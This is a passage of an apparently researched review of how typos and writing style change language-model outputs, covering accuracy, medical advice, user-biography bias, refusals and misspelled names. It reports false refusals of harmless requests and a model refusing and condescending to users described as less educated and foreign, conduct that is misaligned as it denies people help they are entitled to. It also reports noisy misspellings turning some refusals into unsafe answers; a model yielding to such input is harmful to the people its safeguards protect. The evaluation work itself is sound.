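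Results for recognizing a user's intent vary even more. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found losses of less than one point when trained models sorted requests into seven categories. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models that had no training on the task. Among the 28 that scored reasonably well on text without typos, losses ranged from 1.3 to 26 points. Qwen2-7B had the best score on clean text but lost almost nine times as much as the newer Qwen2.5-7B, which lost the least. The exact ranking may differ in other tests, because the study used only 500 requests and one random set of typos. Still, anyone choosing a model for customer messages should test it on messages with errors, because its score on clean text may not predict how well it handles them.

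Training on noisy text can narrow the gap between a model's scores on clean and noisy text without improving its noisy score much. When Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues trained the BLOOM model on text with errors, its score for finding names rose by only 0.5 points on noisy English and fell by 2.2 points on clean English, so most of the narrowing came from the lower clean score.

### Errors in the instruction

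Many of these tests put typos in the material and leave the instruction clean. In *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) instead gave six models clean text to translate and put the errors in the request, as in "Tranzlate dhiss from". They always left the names of the two languages intact.

Spelling errors lowered accuracy more than awkward or simplified phrasing did, and random errors lowered it more than realistic ones. But the choice of the original prompt mattered more than most realistic errors, so a good prompt with a few misspellings could still do better than a poor one with none.

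The translations themselves often changed little. Lower scores mostly came from extra text around the translation, such as an introduction or a repeat of the source sentence, or from an answer in the wrong language. GPT-4o mini's lower scores, however, more often reflected worse translations. An unnecessary introduction is a small nuisance for a person using a chatbot, but it can break a program that expects only the translation.

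The models often produced a valid translation even when the instruction was illegible to a person. One such prompt began "Reaajaky fgo trormm", followed by the names of the languages and the text. When a prompt names two languages and includes a sentence in one of them, translation is by far the most likely request, so the model hardly needs the instruction. Many everyday requests contain similar clues. Typos should lower accuracy more when the task is unusual, which may be why they lowered it so much on the exact instructions in IFEval.

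### Scores that changed because of the grading

In one small experiment, typos seemed to make one of Anthropic's Claude models better at programming. Researchers added typos to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. As the typo rate rose to 16%, the accuracy of the smaller model, Haiku, rose by 22%, while that of the larger model, Opus, fell by 9%.

Haiku's answers got shorter when the text was garbled, which counts against the researchers' first suspicion that typos made it try harder. Two versions of Haiku scored higher with typos on this programming test, but small models from four other families didn't. Haiku did worse with typos on two other benchmarks, so any explanation had to be specific to Haiku and this test.

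The grading program caused this rise. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one answer, and the program checked only the last block. With more typos, Haiku switched from several blocks to a single one in about 20% of cases, so the program was more likely to check the right code. Once the researchers counted every block, Haiku's accuracy no longer rose with the typo rate. Changing only the grading program could raise Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, a far larger effect than most studies report for ordinary typos. Opus also tended to write several blocks, so its 9% fall may not be accurate either.

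The 16% error rate garbled 12 of the 24 words in the sample text, so it seems to count errors per keystroke rather than per word. The researchers put the normal human rate at about 3% on that scale, and models were mostly robust up to that rate.

A similar problem probably affects one result in *LANTERN*. On a harder exam with ten answer choices per question, the small model Gemma-2-2B scored 7.4% on clean questions and 22.2% with typos in 10% of words. Kodavali and Singh count it among the most robust models, but its clean score is suspiciously low, since random guessing would score about 10%. With more typos, the score fell slightly, to 20.8%, as we would expect if its true clean score were a little over 22%. The grading program most likely failed to recognize many of the model's answers to the clean questions.

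*LANTERN* also found no clear effect of typos on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the difficulty of the questions outweighs the effect of the typos. A simpler explanation is that most of the models scored close to the 25% they would get by guessing, so typos could not lower their scores much.

### Results on stronger models

The published losses come mostly from smaller or older models, and none of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. The results for GPT-5.2 are among the most informative about capable models. It lost 0.8 points on MMLU at a 10% typo rate, a drop small enough that it could be chance, especially since the researchers let the models choose their words partly at random. Its 25.5-point loss on exact instructions is too large to be chance, but the typo rate in that test was 70%, far above ordinary typing.

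*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) extends the testing to GPT-5.4, but with only 100 questions from each benchmark, too few to reliably detect a loss of a few points. It does show a loss too large to be chance for the older GPT-4o. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it solved 90% of school math problems without typos and 70% with swapped letters. It solved only 42% of the typo-free problems when answering directly, so reasoning helped a great deal, but typos still lowered its accuracy. On the other three benchmarks, reasoning gave no consistent advantage.

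Typos in languages other than English can lower the accuracy of larger models too. Lee and Lee found this with Korean typos in Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and in Qwen3-235B, which is about 30 times the size of the largest models in their main experiment. In both models, wrong letters within a syllable lowered accuracy more than missing spaces did, as in the smaller models. Capable models seem to lose the least accuracy on exam questions in English, so a test of the newest models should also include other languages and instructions that depend on exact wording.

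## When the style of a message changes the advice given

A chatbot can fully understand a misspelled message and still give different advice than it would if the spelling were correct. Most of the accuracy tests described so far can't show this, because their questions include nothing about the person asking. When someone asks whether to see a doctor, the chatbot has to judge how serious the symptoms are and how far to trust the description, and the way the person writes could affect both judgments.

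### What spelling suggests about the writer

A typo is evidence about the writer as well as the intended word. A reader might take it as a sign that the person was in a hurry, careless, young or writing in a second language.

In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) had 217 people rate pairs of short tweets that differed in the spelling of one word. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the writer of "I'm available today" 78 for carefulness, but 26 when two letters were swapped. The tweet's formality rating fell less, from 67 to 45. Across all the tweets, including some with deliberate spellings like "2morrow", people guessed that the writers were about 33 years old with standard spelling and 22 without it.

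Twelve language models rated the same tweets. When GPT-5 saw both versions of a tweet together, its average ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. Much of that agreement comes from rating every unusual spelling as less careful and less formal. GPT-5's correlation with people was only 0.52 on how much each spelling changed the rating, and the best model reached 0.58.

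Models have therefore learned roughly what people associate with bad spelling. But in this experiment they received instructions to judge the writer, with the unusual word marked. The experiment doesn't show that a model makes such judgments when someone asks about a rash, or that these judgments affect its answer.

### Typos in messages to a doctor

The main evidence on typos and medical advice comes from Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*. They took about 200 patient messages, some from Reddit and some from artificial cancer cases, and altered each one in nine ways. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the language uncertain or colorful, added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, and put the whole text in lower case or capitals. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med then answered the messages.

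The researchers extracted three decisions from each answer: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or another medical resource. As a baseline, they subtracted the rate at which these decisions changed between repeated answers to the unaltered messages.

With typos, the advice on managing at home changed 7.0 points more often than the baseline. The advice on seeing a clinician changed 3.1 points more often, and the advice on tests and other resources 0.9 points. These figures count changes in both directions. The researchers also counted only the changes toward less care, and for managing at home the results were:

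| Alteration | Any change in the advice | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Swapped gender | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The last column can be higher than the one before it because it uses only the messages for which the researchers had a reliable answer from a clinician.

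Typos made the advice less consistent, but there is only weak evidence that they made models recommend managing at home more often. The margin of error on the 1.0-point rise runs from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 3.6. If the first two columns count the same messages, about six of the seven extra points were changes from managing at home to seeking more care. Two smaller effects pointed toward less care, though both margins of error come close to zero. Models dropped a recommended visit 1.9 points more often and wrongly switched to managing at home 1.8 points more often.

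Colorful language, meaning exclamations and intensifiers as in "Oh god, I've developed a rash", had a much larger effect. Half of the additional changes in advice were toward managing at home, and most of these appear to have been wrong. For most of the alterations, models were also more likely to drop a recommended visit for women than for men.

Press coverage made the result for typos sound stronger than it was. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage for all nine alterations, and gave typos as an example. That range matches the paper's summary of changes in either direction. Changes toward managing at home increased by 1.0 to 6.5 points, and the increase was smallest for typos. The confusion is understandable, because the paper's own list of findings describes the figure as a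 shift "for self-management suggestions" without giving its direction.

The typos were not very realistic. The program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, which would affect about 14% of five-letter words, only slightly above the estimate for phone typing. But it chose the letters at random, producing errors like "feWw" and "somekthing" that probably do more harm than realistic typos.

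Gourabathina and colleagues also repeated the test with the randomness in the models' answers turned off. They write that unaltered messages should then never produce a change in the advice. But for advice on managing at home, their table lists a change rate of 24% for unaltered messages and 24.8% for messages with typos. If the 24% is a real baseline, typos added less than one percentage point, but if it is a mistake, the other figures in the table are hard to trust.

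In a separate test on about 1,300 medical cases, typos lowered the accuracy of the models' diagnoses by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on whether the model read a case description, a conversation or a summary. This is a large effect for so few typos. But all seven alterations, including lower case and swapped gender, lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points, even though the researchers had removed cases where gender mattered medically. It would be surprising if such different changes all had similar effects, so something else that differed between the original and altered runs may explain part of the drop.

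### Typos in other clinical text

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* that models performed fairly well despite much heavier errors. The researchers added typos, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words. Three models (a version of GPT, a Llama model and an older medical model called BlueBERT) then classified the emotion in tweets or the type of disease in medical abstracts. GPT and Llama also answered questions about medical notes.

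The paper's main result is that performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 cases. These aren't 270 separate experiments, because the total counts each test three or four times, once for each way of scoring it. The 72 distinct tests give a similar proportion:

| Type of error | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
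| Words that sound alike | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Missing words did the most harm, probably because a model can't always recover the information lost with them. A misspelled word usually keeps most of its letters.

Some of the improvements were lucky. The correct label for one abstract about gallbladder cancer was "digestive system disease", but the model labelled it as a tumor. When typos garbled "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model chose the correct label. In a real message, overlooking the word "cancer" would be a serious failure.

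These tasks have fixed answers and don't involve deciding what care someone needs. A model could do well on them and still give inconsistent advice. The results do, however, make it less likely that typos generally prevent models from understanding medical text.

### Comparing models with physicians

If a change in style also changes a physician's advice, the new style may have altered the apparent facts of the case. Two follow-up studies therefore gave the same altered messages to people and models. Both studies changed the tone of the message or the patient's gender, and neither tested typos.

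Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 36 medical students and four models on 800 versions of medical cases for *The MedPerturb Dataset*. They concluded that gender and style affected the models more than the students. They measured this using mutual information, which describes how well the decision on the original message predicts the decision on the altered one.

Mutual information is a poor way to compare the two groups on managing at home, because the models almost never recommended it and the measure is always low when nearly every answer is the same. A model that recommends managing at home for 1 patient in 100 and never changes its answer would score 0.08 bits, the unit for this measure. A student who recommends it for 40 patients in 100 and changes the answer for 20 of the 100, ten in each direction, would score 0.26 bits and so look more stable than the model.

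The students' advice was not always consistent either. When they read an AI-written summary of a conversation with the patient instead of the original case description, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often, while the models' recommendations hardly changed. The summaries may have left out details that made the cases sound serious.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, provide a better comparison, with 7,356 annotations from ten qualified physicians. For each case, the correct answer was whatever most of the three physicians who read the original version had recommended. The researchers then looked at the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for the original and altered versions. Accuracy on these cases changed by the following number of points:

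| | Overall | Manage at home | See a clinician | Tests or referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

(DeepSeek's overall figure doesn't match the other three, which average −10.9.)

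The physicians look stable in this table largely because of how the researchers chose the cases. They kept only cases where the physicians' majority answer hadn't changed, so at least two of the three physicians had to be right both times. Choosing cases where GPT-4o's answer stayed the same would make GPT-4o look stable. The table is still good evidence that models change their advice in cases where physicians don't, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but it can't show how much more sensitive models are than physicians overall.

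High accuracy on the original messages didn't guarantee stability. GPT-4o started at 91.7%, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but colorful language lowered its accuracy by 10.1 points across all cases. MedGemma had the lowest original accuracy but was among the most stable.

The errors also differ in direction from those in the earlier study, which emphasized people missing out on care. In both comparisons with people, models tended to recommend more care than people did, and the altered messages in the 2026 study often increased this tendency. An unusual style therefore does not always lead models to recommend less care. All five models in the 2026 study are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may respond less to tone.

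### Understanding a message and still misjudging it

A change in advice alone isn't enough to tell whether a model misread the message or understood it and then made a worse decision. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Script Gap*, which studied people who write Indian languages or Nepali in Latin letters, as many do on their phones. Like a typo, this changes the spelling but not the meaning, although it isn't a typing error.

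Researchers gave models 3,153 real WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborn babies, and asked whether each was an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. The four best models labelled 12.8% of the non-emergencies written in native scripts as too vague, and 25.2% of those written in Latin letters. One message in Latin letters asked what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o correctly described it as a general question on that subject, but still labelled it too vague.

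The messages in the two scripts came from different people, so their content could also differ. To control for this, Khullar and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate 453 English health messages into both scripts. Qwen3-32B then sorted them while writing out its reasoning, and GPT-5.1 judged from the reasoning whether Qwen had understood each message. On pairs where it had understood both versions, Qwen scored 74.8 out of 100 in native scripts and 70.9 in Latin letters. Its score in English was 74.7.

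The remaining gap of about four points suggests that models can understand unfamiliar spelling and still make worse decisions. But this estimate relies on one model judging another's reasoning, and Qwen may have missed details without the judge noticing.

Correcting the spelling first can also do harm. When GPT-4o rewrote every message in native script and reasoned about it before choosing a label, it caught 51.7% of the emergency messages written in Latin letters, down from 64.3%. It caught 69.3% when it did this only for the messages it had first labelled too vague.

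### Users described as less educated or non-native

Much larger differences appear when a prompt describes the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. One user was a Harvard-educated neuroscientist. Another was Alexei, from a small Russian village, who wrote "book learning not my strong".

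Claude Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused to answer 10.9% of questions when a biography described the user as less educated and foreign, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused only 3.0% when the biography described a less educated American, so low education alone didn't cause the extra refusals. GPT-4 rarely refused questions from any group.

Accuracy followed a similar pattern. In a test with closely matched biographies, Claude answered 94.8% of science questions correctly for an educated Iranian user and 69.3% for a less educated one. For American users, the figures were 94.1% and 91.7%. GPT-4 scored between 95.4% and 96.2% for all four users.

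In their analysis of refusals, Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. In some of these, Claude seems to have confused its own role with the user's. When asked about investing, it said it was speaking in "simple, broken English" and described life in "my village". The prompt placed the user's biography directly before the question without explaining it, so Claude may have continued in the user's voice. If so, the result is less relevant to ordinary chatbots, though the responses were no better for the users in the experiment.

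*Native Design Bias* (2024) also found that models adapted badly to information about a user. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet to respond as if to a non-native English speaker, it answered several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian. GPT-3.5 made more mistakes because it repeated the instructions instead of answering. In another test, three models first guessed whether the writer was a native speaker, and then did better on prompts from native speakers, whether or not they had guessed correctly.

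These descriptions and dialects are much more obvious cues than a typo, and the models are old. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested health, salary and legal advice from models including the newer GPT-5.2. They used questions where the right advice did not depend on race, and indicated the user's race through a name, an earlier conversation, a direct statement or African American dialect.

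How users indicated their race affected the advice more than which race they indicated. When Black and white users gave the same kind of cue, such as a name, the changes in advice for the two groups had a correlation of about 0.98. The correlation was about 0.66 when users of the same race gave different kinds of cue. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues seemed to favor Black users and others white users.

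A likely reason is that adding any name to a prompt changes the answers somewhat, whatever kind of person the name suggests. The same could be true of typos. A model that changes its advice after a typo may have inferred something about the writer, or it may just be responding to different tokens. Gourabathina and colleagues describe their results as general brittleness and don't claim that any particular alteration reliably pushes the advice in one direction.

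Researchers could test why typos change a model's advice by giving it the same misspelled message with different explanations, such as that the writer is a surgeon typing on a train or someone who left school at twelve. If the advice depended on the explanation, the model would be using its assumptions about the writer. If typos had the same effect with both explanations, it would be more likely that the model is just sensitive to small changes in the text.

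### Adapting the wording without changing the care

A chatbot can treat everyone fairly without answering everyone in the same words. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a national assessment in which only 12% of American adults had proficient health literacy and 36% had basic skills or less. Many people, including some who spell perfectly, would benefit from plainer medical advice.

Suppose a cancer patient whose treatment can cause serious skin reactions asks about a new rash. A technical answer might mention immune-related dermatitis, tell the patient to contact the oncology team that day, and list the signs of an emergency. A plainer answer could say, "Your cancer drug may be causing this rash. Call your cancer team today. Go to the emergency room if your skin blisters or you have trouble breathing." Both answers recommend the same care. Leaving out the emergency signs would also make the answer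 easier to read, but it could put the patient at risk.

*MIRA* (2026) calls this second kind of change "underinformative simplification". It tests for this by varying how formal a question is separately from how much medical knowledge it seems to show, to see which leads to a less informative answer.

Copying the user's style is harder to justify. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several English dialects compared possible replies from an assistant. In their comments, they often objected to replies that used the informal grammar they would accept from a user. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that models mostly avoid copying grammatical mistakes, but that prompts with weaker vocabulary and organization tend to get replies with the same weaknesses. This may be partly because a poorly organized prompt gives a model less usable information. Weaker replies are still a problem for someone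 who wants help with a job application because they find writing difficult.

Sometimes the errors are relevant to the person's care. Confusion can be a symptom of a stroke or low blood sugar, so a person whose writing suddenly becomes garbled may need urgent help. A message full of typos may also contain a mistyped dose, so the number is worth checking. Someone who seems unlikely to follow complicated instructions for home treatment may be safer seeing a clinician. These are all reasons to ask a question or offer more help, and it is hard to think of a case where bad spelling would justify less care for the same symptoms.

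Researchers testing for unequal treatment should therefore score the recommended action separately from the wording, and ask physicians whether any difference in the action is justified. They should also check whether the advice is right. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies. A model could make that mistake equally often for careful and careless typists, and a test of consistency alone would not detect it.

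## Whether typos change refusals

A refusal, like medical advice, depends on what the model thinks the user is asking and why. Typos can change that judgment. In tests on harmful requests with typos, models have refused some requests they otherwise answered and answered some they otherwise refused. At ordinary typo rates, many of these changes might have happened without the typos. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on harmless requests.

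### Refusal as a decision about intent

Let p be the probability, given the text of a message, that the user wants something harmful. Answering a harmful request has a cost H, and refusing a harmless one has a cost B. Refusing is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + H)

If answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a model should refuse when the probability that a request is harmful exceeds 10%. A typo that raises this probability from 1% to 3% shouldn't change the decision, but one that raises it from 8% to 12% should. Models don't do this calculation explicitly, but we should expect typos to matter most for borderline requests.

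Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes safety refusals from refusals that occur because the model lacks an ability or the request is underspecified. When a model replies "I'm not sure what you mean" to a garbled message, it is declining to answer but not judging the user.

The reason a model gives for refusing doesn't always show how it read the request. When the researchers steered Gemma-2-9B's activations in a direction derived from requests it couldn't carry out, refusals citing inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50, although the harmful requests were unchanged.

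Suppose someone who wants to stop a program written in the language Python types "How do I kill a Python prosess?" If the chatbot refuses because it thinks the user wants to hurt a snake, it has misread the question. If it replies that it can't help with killing processes, it has read the question correctly and refused anyway. If it also refuses the correctly spelled question one time in five, a single refusal of the misspelled version may have nothing to do with the typo.

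### Typos in harmful requests

In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested how several open models respond to harmful requests with accidental imperfections. They made realistic changes that kept the meaning, such as typos and paraphrases. These changes made the models' safety behavior less stable, turning some refusals into unsafe answers and some unsafe answers into refusals. But a paraphrase replaces whole words and can change the tone, so the overall finding doesn't show how much typos contributed.

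David and colleagues gave three small open models 50 harmful requests, each in a clean version, a version with a few ordinary errors and a version with very heavy noise. The judge model declined to assess one request, which left 294 pairs of replies, each comparing the clean version with one of the other two. The decision to refuse or comply changed in 27 pairs (9.2%), with 12 changes toward refusal and 15 toward compliance.

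That split is not evidence that typos make refusals more or less likely. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70% of the time. The models gave three more answers in 294 pairs, a net change of one percentage point. But with only 49 different requests, the test could easily have missed a real shift of a few percentage points.

The paper reports that the changes toward compliance were concentrated under very heavy noise, with rates of 20% for Llama-3.1-8B, 16% for Gemma-4-E4B and 8% for Qwen3-8B. With 49 pairs per model, these rates amount to 22 changes. Only 15 changes were toward compliance, so the rates probably include changes toward refusal as well. That would leave about 5 changes in 147 pairs, or 3%, for the lighter errors, which are much closer to ordinary typing.

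Misreading can't explain all of the changes. Under very heavy noise, Llama's decision changed in about 10 of 49 pairs, but the judge found only one pair in which Llama interpreted the two versions as different requests. If the judge was right, at least nine of the changes had another cause. Gemma changed its decision in about eight pairs and misread about seven, so misreading could account for nearly all of its changes. These comparisons are rough, because a short refusal gives little evidence of how the model understood the request.

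Llama refused one clean request in a single sentence. When the same request was full of typos, it gave a longer reply that correctly named the crime and said it couldn't help, but then provided general background information. Llama clearly understood the request, but the typos seem to have weakened its refusal. Whether the second reply counts as compliance depends on how the grader treats partial answers.

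### How much refusals vary without typos

David and colleagues had no rerun for comparison. Their models always chose the most probable next token, but even with that setting, replies can vary a little between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, used the same setting to run 876 harmful requests five times on each of four small models. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 4.9% to 12.0% of requests, depending on the model. Larsen suggests that the cause may be tiny rounding differences in the hardware's calculations.

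Two of the models appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. Across five runs, the label changed for 5.1% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B and 12.0% with Qwen3-8B. A label is more likely to change across five runs than across two. If one of the five replies has a different label from the rest, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, and if the replies split three to two, 6 of the 10 disagree. Two runs would therefore disagree about half as often, for roughly 2.5% of requests with Llama and 6% with Qwen.

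Llama's 20% under very heavy noise is well above that baseline, so the noise probably affected its refusals. Qwen's 8% isn't clearly different from ordinary variation, and neither is the 3% for the lighter errors across all three models. The two studies used different requests and grading methods, so this comparison can't replace a proper rerun.

When Larsen had the models generate words partly at random, as chatbots usually do, the label changed for 13% to 24% of requests in five runs. Across all the settings tested, labels were least stable for requests about copyright, where it's often unclear whether answering would be harmful. For 89% of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 16 of 20 replies had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were that unstable. This fits the idea that small disturbances matter most for requests near the threshold for refusing.

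The choice of judge also affected the results. Llama's labels changed for 32% of requests across all 20 runs when one model judged the replies, and for 27% when another model judged the same replies. That difference of about five points is larger than the 3% change rate for the lighter typos.

### Whether models refuse less often

A larger test hints that misspellings make models more likely to answer unsafe requests, though only in older models. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gave eight models 440 potentially unsafe requests, with and without misspellings. Gemma-7B answered 18% of the requests without misspellings and 12 percentage points more with them. Llama-3-8B answered 22% without misspellings and 8 points more with them. Both increases are too large to be chance in the choice of requests. For the other six models, the change ranged from a fall of 2 points to a rise of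 5.

Those smaller changes could easily be ordinary variation. When Xie and colleagues turned off the randomness in six of the models but kept the requests clean, the share of requests answered changed by −3 to +5 points. Gemma-7B's share rose by 3 points and Llama-3-8B's by 1, so such variation probably doesn't explain their larger increases with misspellings.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4 wrote the misspellings while paraphrasing each request. They may not resemble human typing, and GPT-4 could have changed other wording too, which may partly explain the larger increases. Not every extra answer is harmful, because the test includes topics on which developers disagree, such as drafting a lease.

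The scoring may also hide some effects of typos. Xie and colleagues count a reply as a refusal unless it contains substantial help with the request, so nonsense counts as a refusal. A model that couldn't understand misspelled requests would look safer on this test. The published figures are also net changes. GPT-3.5 stayed at 16%, but typos could have made it refuse some requests it had helped with and help with others it had refused.

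### Harmless requests that look harmful

A false refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request, often because the request contains a word associated with harm. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, contains 250 harmless prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones that it should refuse, according to *Refusal Tokens* (2024). *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that the prompts come in contrasting pairs, which match harmless questions about things like killing a process with unsafe ones. A model can't do well on both kinds of prompt just by reacting to the word "kill".

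*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model refusing a harmless question that it understood. When asked "How can I smash my exam next week?", the small model Llama-3.2-1B said it couldn't help, then offered help with studying. The question had no typos, so a spelling corrector wouldn't have prevented the refusal.

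They blame safety training that repeats stock refusals. In their experiment, the false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 63% to 84% as the share of safety examples in the training data increased from zero to 40%. The 63% is surprisingly high for a model trained without safety examples, so the trend is more informative than the rates. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that models made fewer false refusals when they were trained to explain the problem with a request without a stock refusal sentence. Their decisions also depended on more of the meaningful words in the request.

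If a model relies on a few words to decide whether to refuse, a typo could either prevent a false refusal or cause one. In the question about the Python process, a typo in "kill" might prevent a false refusal by obscuring the word that might trigger it, while a typo in "process" might cause one by obscuring the word that shows the question is harmless. A model that considers the whole question should be less sensitive to both typos, especially if the user also mentions a frozen computer.

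No published test seems to have added ordinary typos to a false-refusal benchmark. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing model safety, runs several collections of harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as one about killing a Python process, but these test misleading wording, not misspelling. Language models wrote the 580 prompts in XSB, a newer benchmark from *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025). People then filtered and corrected them, which makes sense for a general benchmark but removes errors that real users would make.

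David and colleagues added typos to harmless requests too, but they counted changed refusals only for harmful ones, and the harmless requests were general instructions that models would rarely refuse. Other research shows that false refusals can depend on a prompt's wording and on who the user seems to be. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models tended to refuse more often when the prompt didn't force them to answer. With such prompts, Llama-2-13B refused 74% of the time on a task about offensive language. Typos could have a similar effect, but a change in instructions is too different from a misspelling to show how large that effect would be.

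### What would settle the question

Researchers could test whether typos make refusals consistently more or less likely by running each request several times without typos and several times with ordinary typos at a rate of about 10%. Larsen recommends at least three runs per request. A second control with some other trivial edit would show whether any effect is specific to typos.

Counting flips and subtracting the number that occur between clean runs can miss a typo's effect. Suppose a model refuses a clean request 80% of the time and the same request with a typo 90% of the time. Two clean runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A clean run and a noisy one disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26%. The flip rate falls even though the typo makes refusal more likely.

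A better test would estimate each request's refusal rate with and without typos and compare the two. If the average difference is clearly above or below zero, typos make the model refuse more or less often overall. If the average is near zero but the differences for individual requests are larger than the variation between repeated runs can explain, typos raise the refusal rate for some requests and lower it for others.

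The sample would need to be much larger than 49 requests. If 9% of decisions change between one run of the clean request and one run of the noisy version, detecting a net shift of two percentage points with 80% probability would take about 1,800 different requests per model. Detecting a three-point shift would take about 800. Running each request several times would reduce these numbers somewhat, but running a few requests many times can't show how a model would respond to other requests.

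Researchers should also choose the requests before seeing how the model responds to them. If they kept only the requests whose typo-free versions the model had refused, every change would be toward compliance, even if the typos had no effect.

Graders should record partial answers and requests for clarification, such as "Did you mean a Python process?", separately from refusals. They should also check whether the model understood the question. The test should include both harmless requests and similar harmful ones, because a model that answered everything would make no false refusals but would also answer the harmful requests.

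## Misspelled names and factual answers

When a user misspells a name, a chatbot can understand the request and still answer about the wrong thing. A factual answer must be grounded, meaning tied to the right real-world entity and to facts or sources about it. If the chatbot picks the wrong entity, its answer won't address the question, even if its facts are accurate and its sources genuine.

### Why names are harder than other words

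The rest of a sentence usually rules out most other readings of a misspelled ordinary word, but it helps much less with a misspelled name. Any person's name fits "When was ... born?", so the model has to rely mostly on the letters.

Most names are rare, so a model's prior probability for an obscure one could easily be several times too high or too low. An unfamiliar name one letter away from a famous one may be another person's name rather than a misspelling.

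In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected over 12,000 real personal names that differ by exactly one letter from the name of a place, organization, medical syndrome, mineral or bacterium, such as the surname Adomite, which resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into two-sentence texts, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site, and had 12 language models pick out the personal names. GPT-5 found 97% of popular first names, 72% of the collected names, and only 12% of those that resemble minerals.

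The texts make the problem look worse than it would be in most messages, because the researchers wrote them to fit either a person or a thing. The phrase "traces of," for example, suggests a mineral. In a survey, 204 volunteers recognized only about two-thirds of a sample of the names that models often got wrong. The comparison with popular first names also mixes two effects, since the other names are both rarer and easier to confuse. Equally rare names that don't resemble anything else would have been a better control. Still, none of these names contained a typo, and a system that treats every near-match as a misspelling would get many real people's names wrong.

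### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a patient takes hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure, and types, "My doctor put me on hydrolyzine for blood pressure. How does it work?" There is no drug called hydrolyzine. The closest name is hydroxyzine, an antihistamine for itching and anxiety, which is one letter away. Hydralazine is two letters away. The chatbot's reply could go four ways:

| Outcome | Possible reply |
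|---|---|
| Right entity recovered | "Hydralazine relaxes your blood vessels, which lowers the pressure." |
| Wrong entity substituted | "Hydroxyzine blocks histamine, which relieves itching and anxiety." |
| Non-existent entity accepted | "Hydrolyzine is a newer drug that slows your heart rate." |
| Uncertainty admitted | "I don't know a drug called hydrolyzine. Does the label say hydralazine?" |

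In this example, the spelling suggests hydroxyzine, but the context suggests hydralazine, which is the drug the patient means. Suppose people ask about both drugs equally often, but someone who means hydroxyzine is ten times as likely to type "hydrolyzine". From the spelling alone, the probability of hydralazine is 9%. If questions about hydralazine mention blood pressure 50 times as often as questions about hydroxyzine, that phrase raises the probability to 83%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the interpretation can depend on a few words that the patient might easily have left out.

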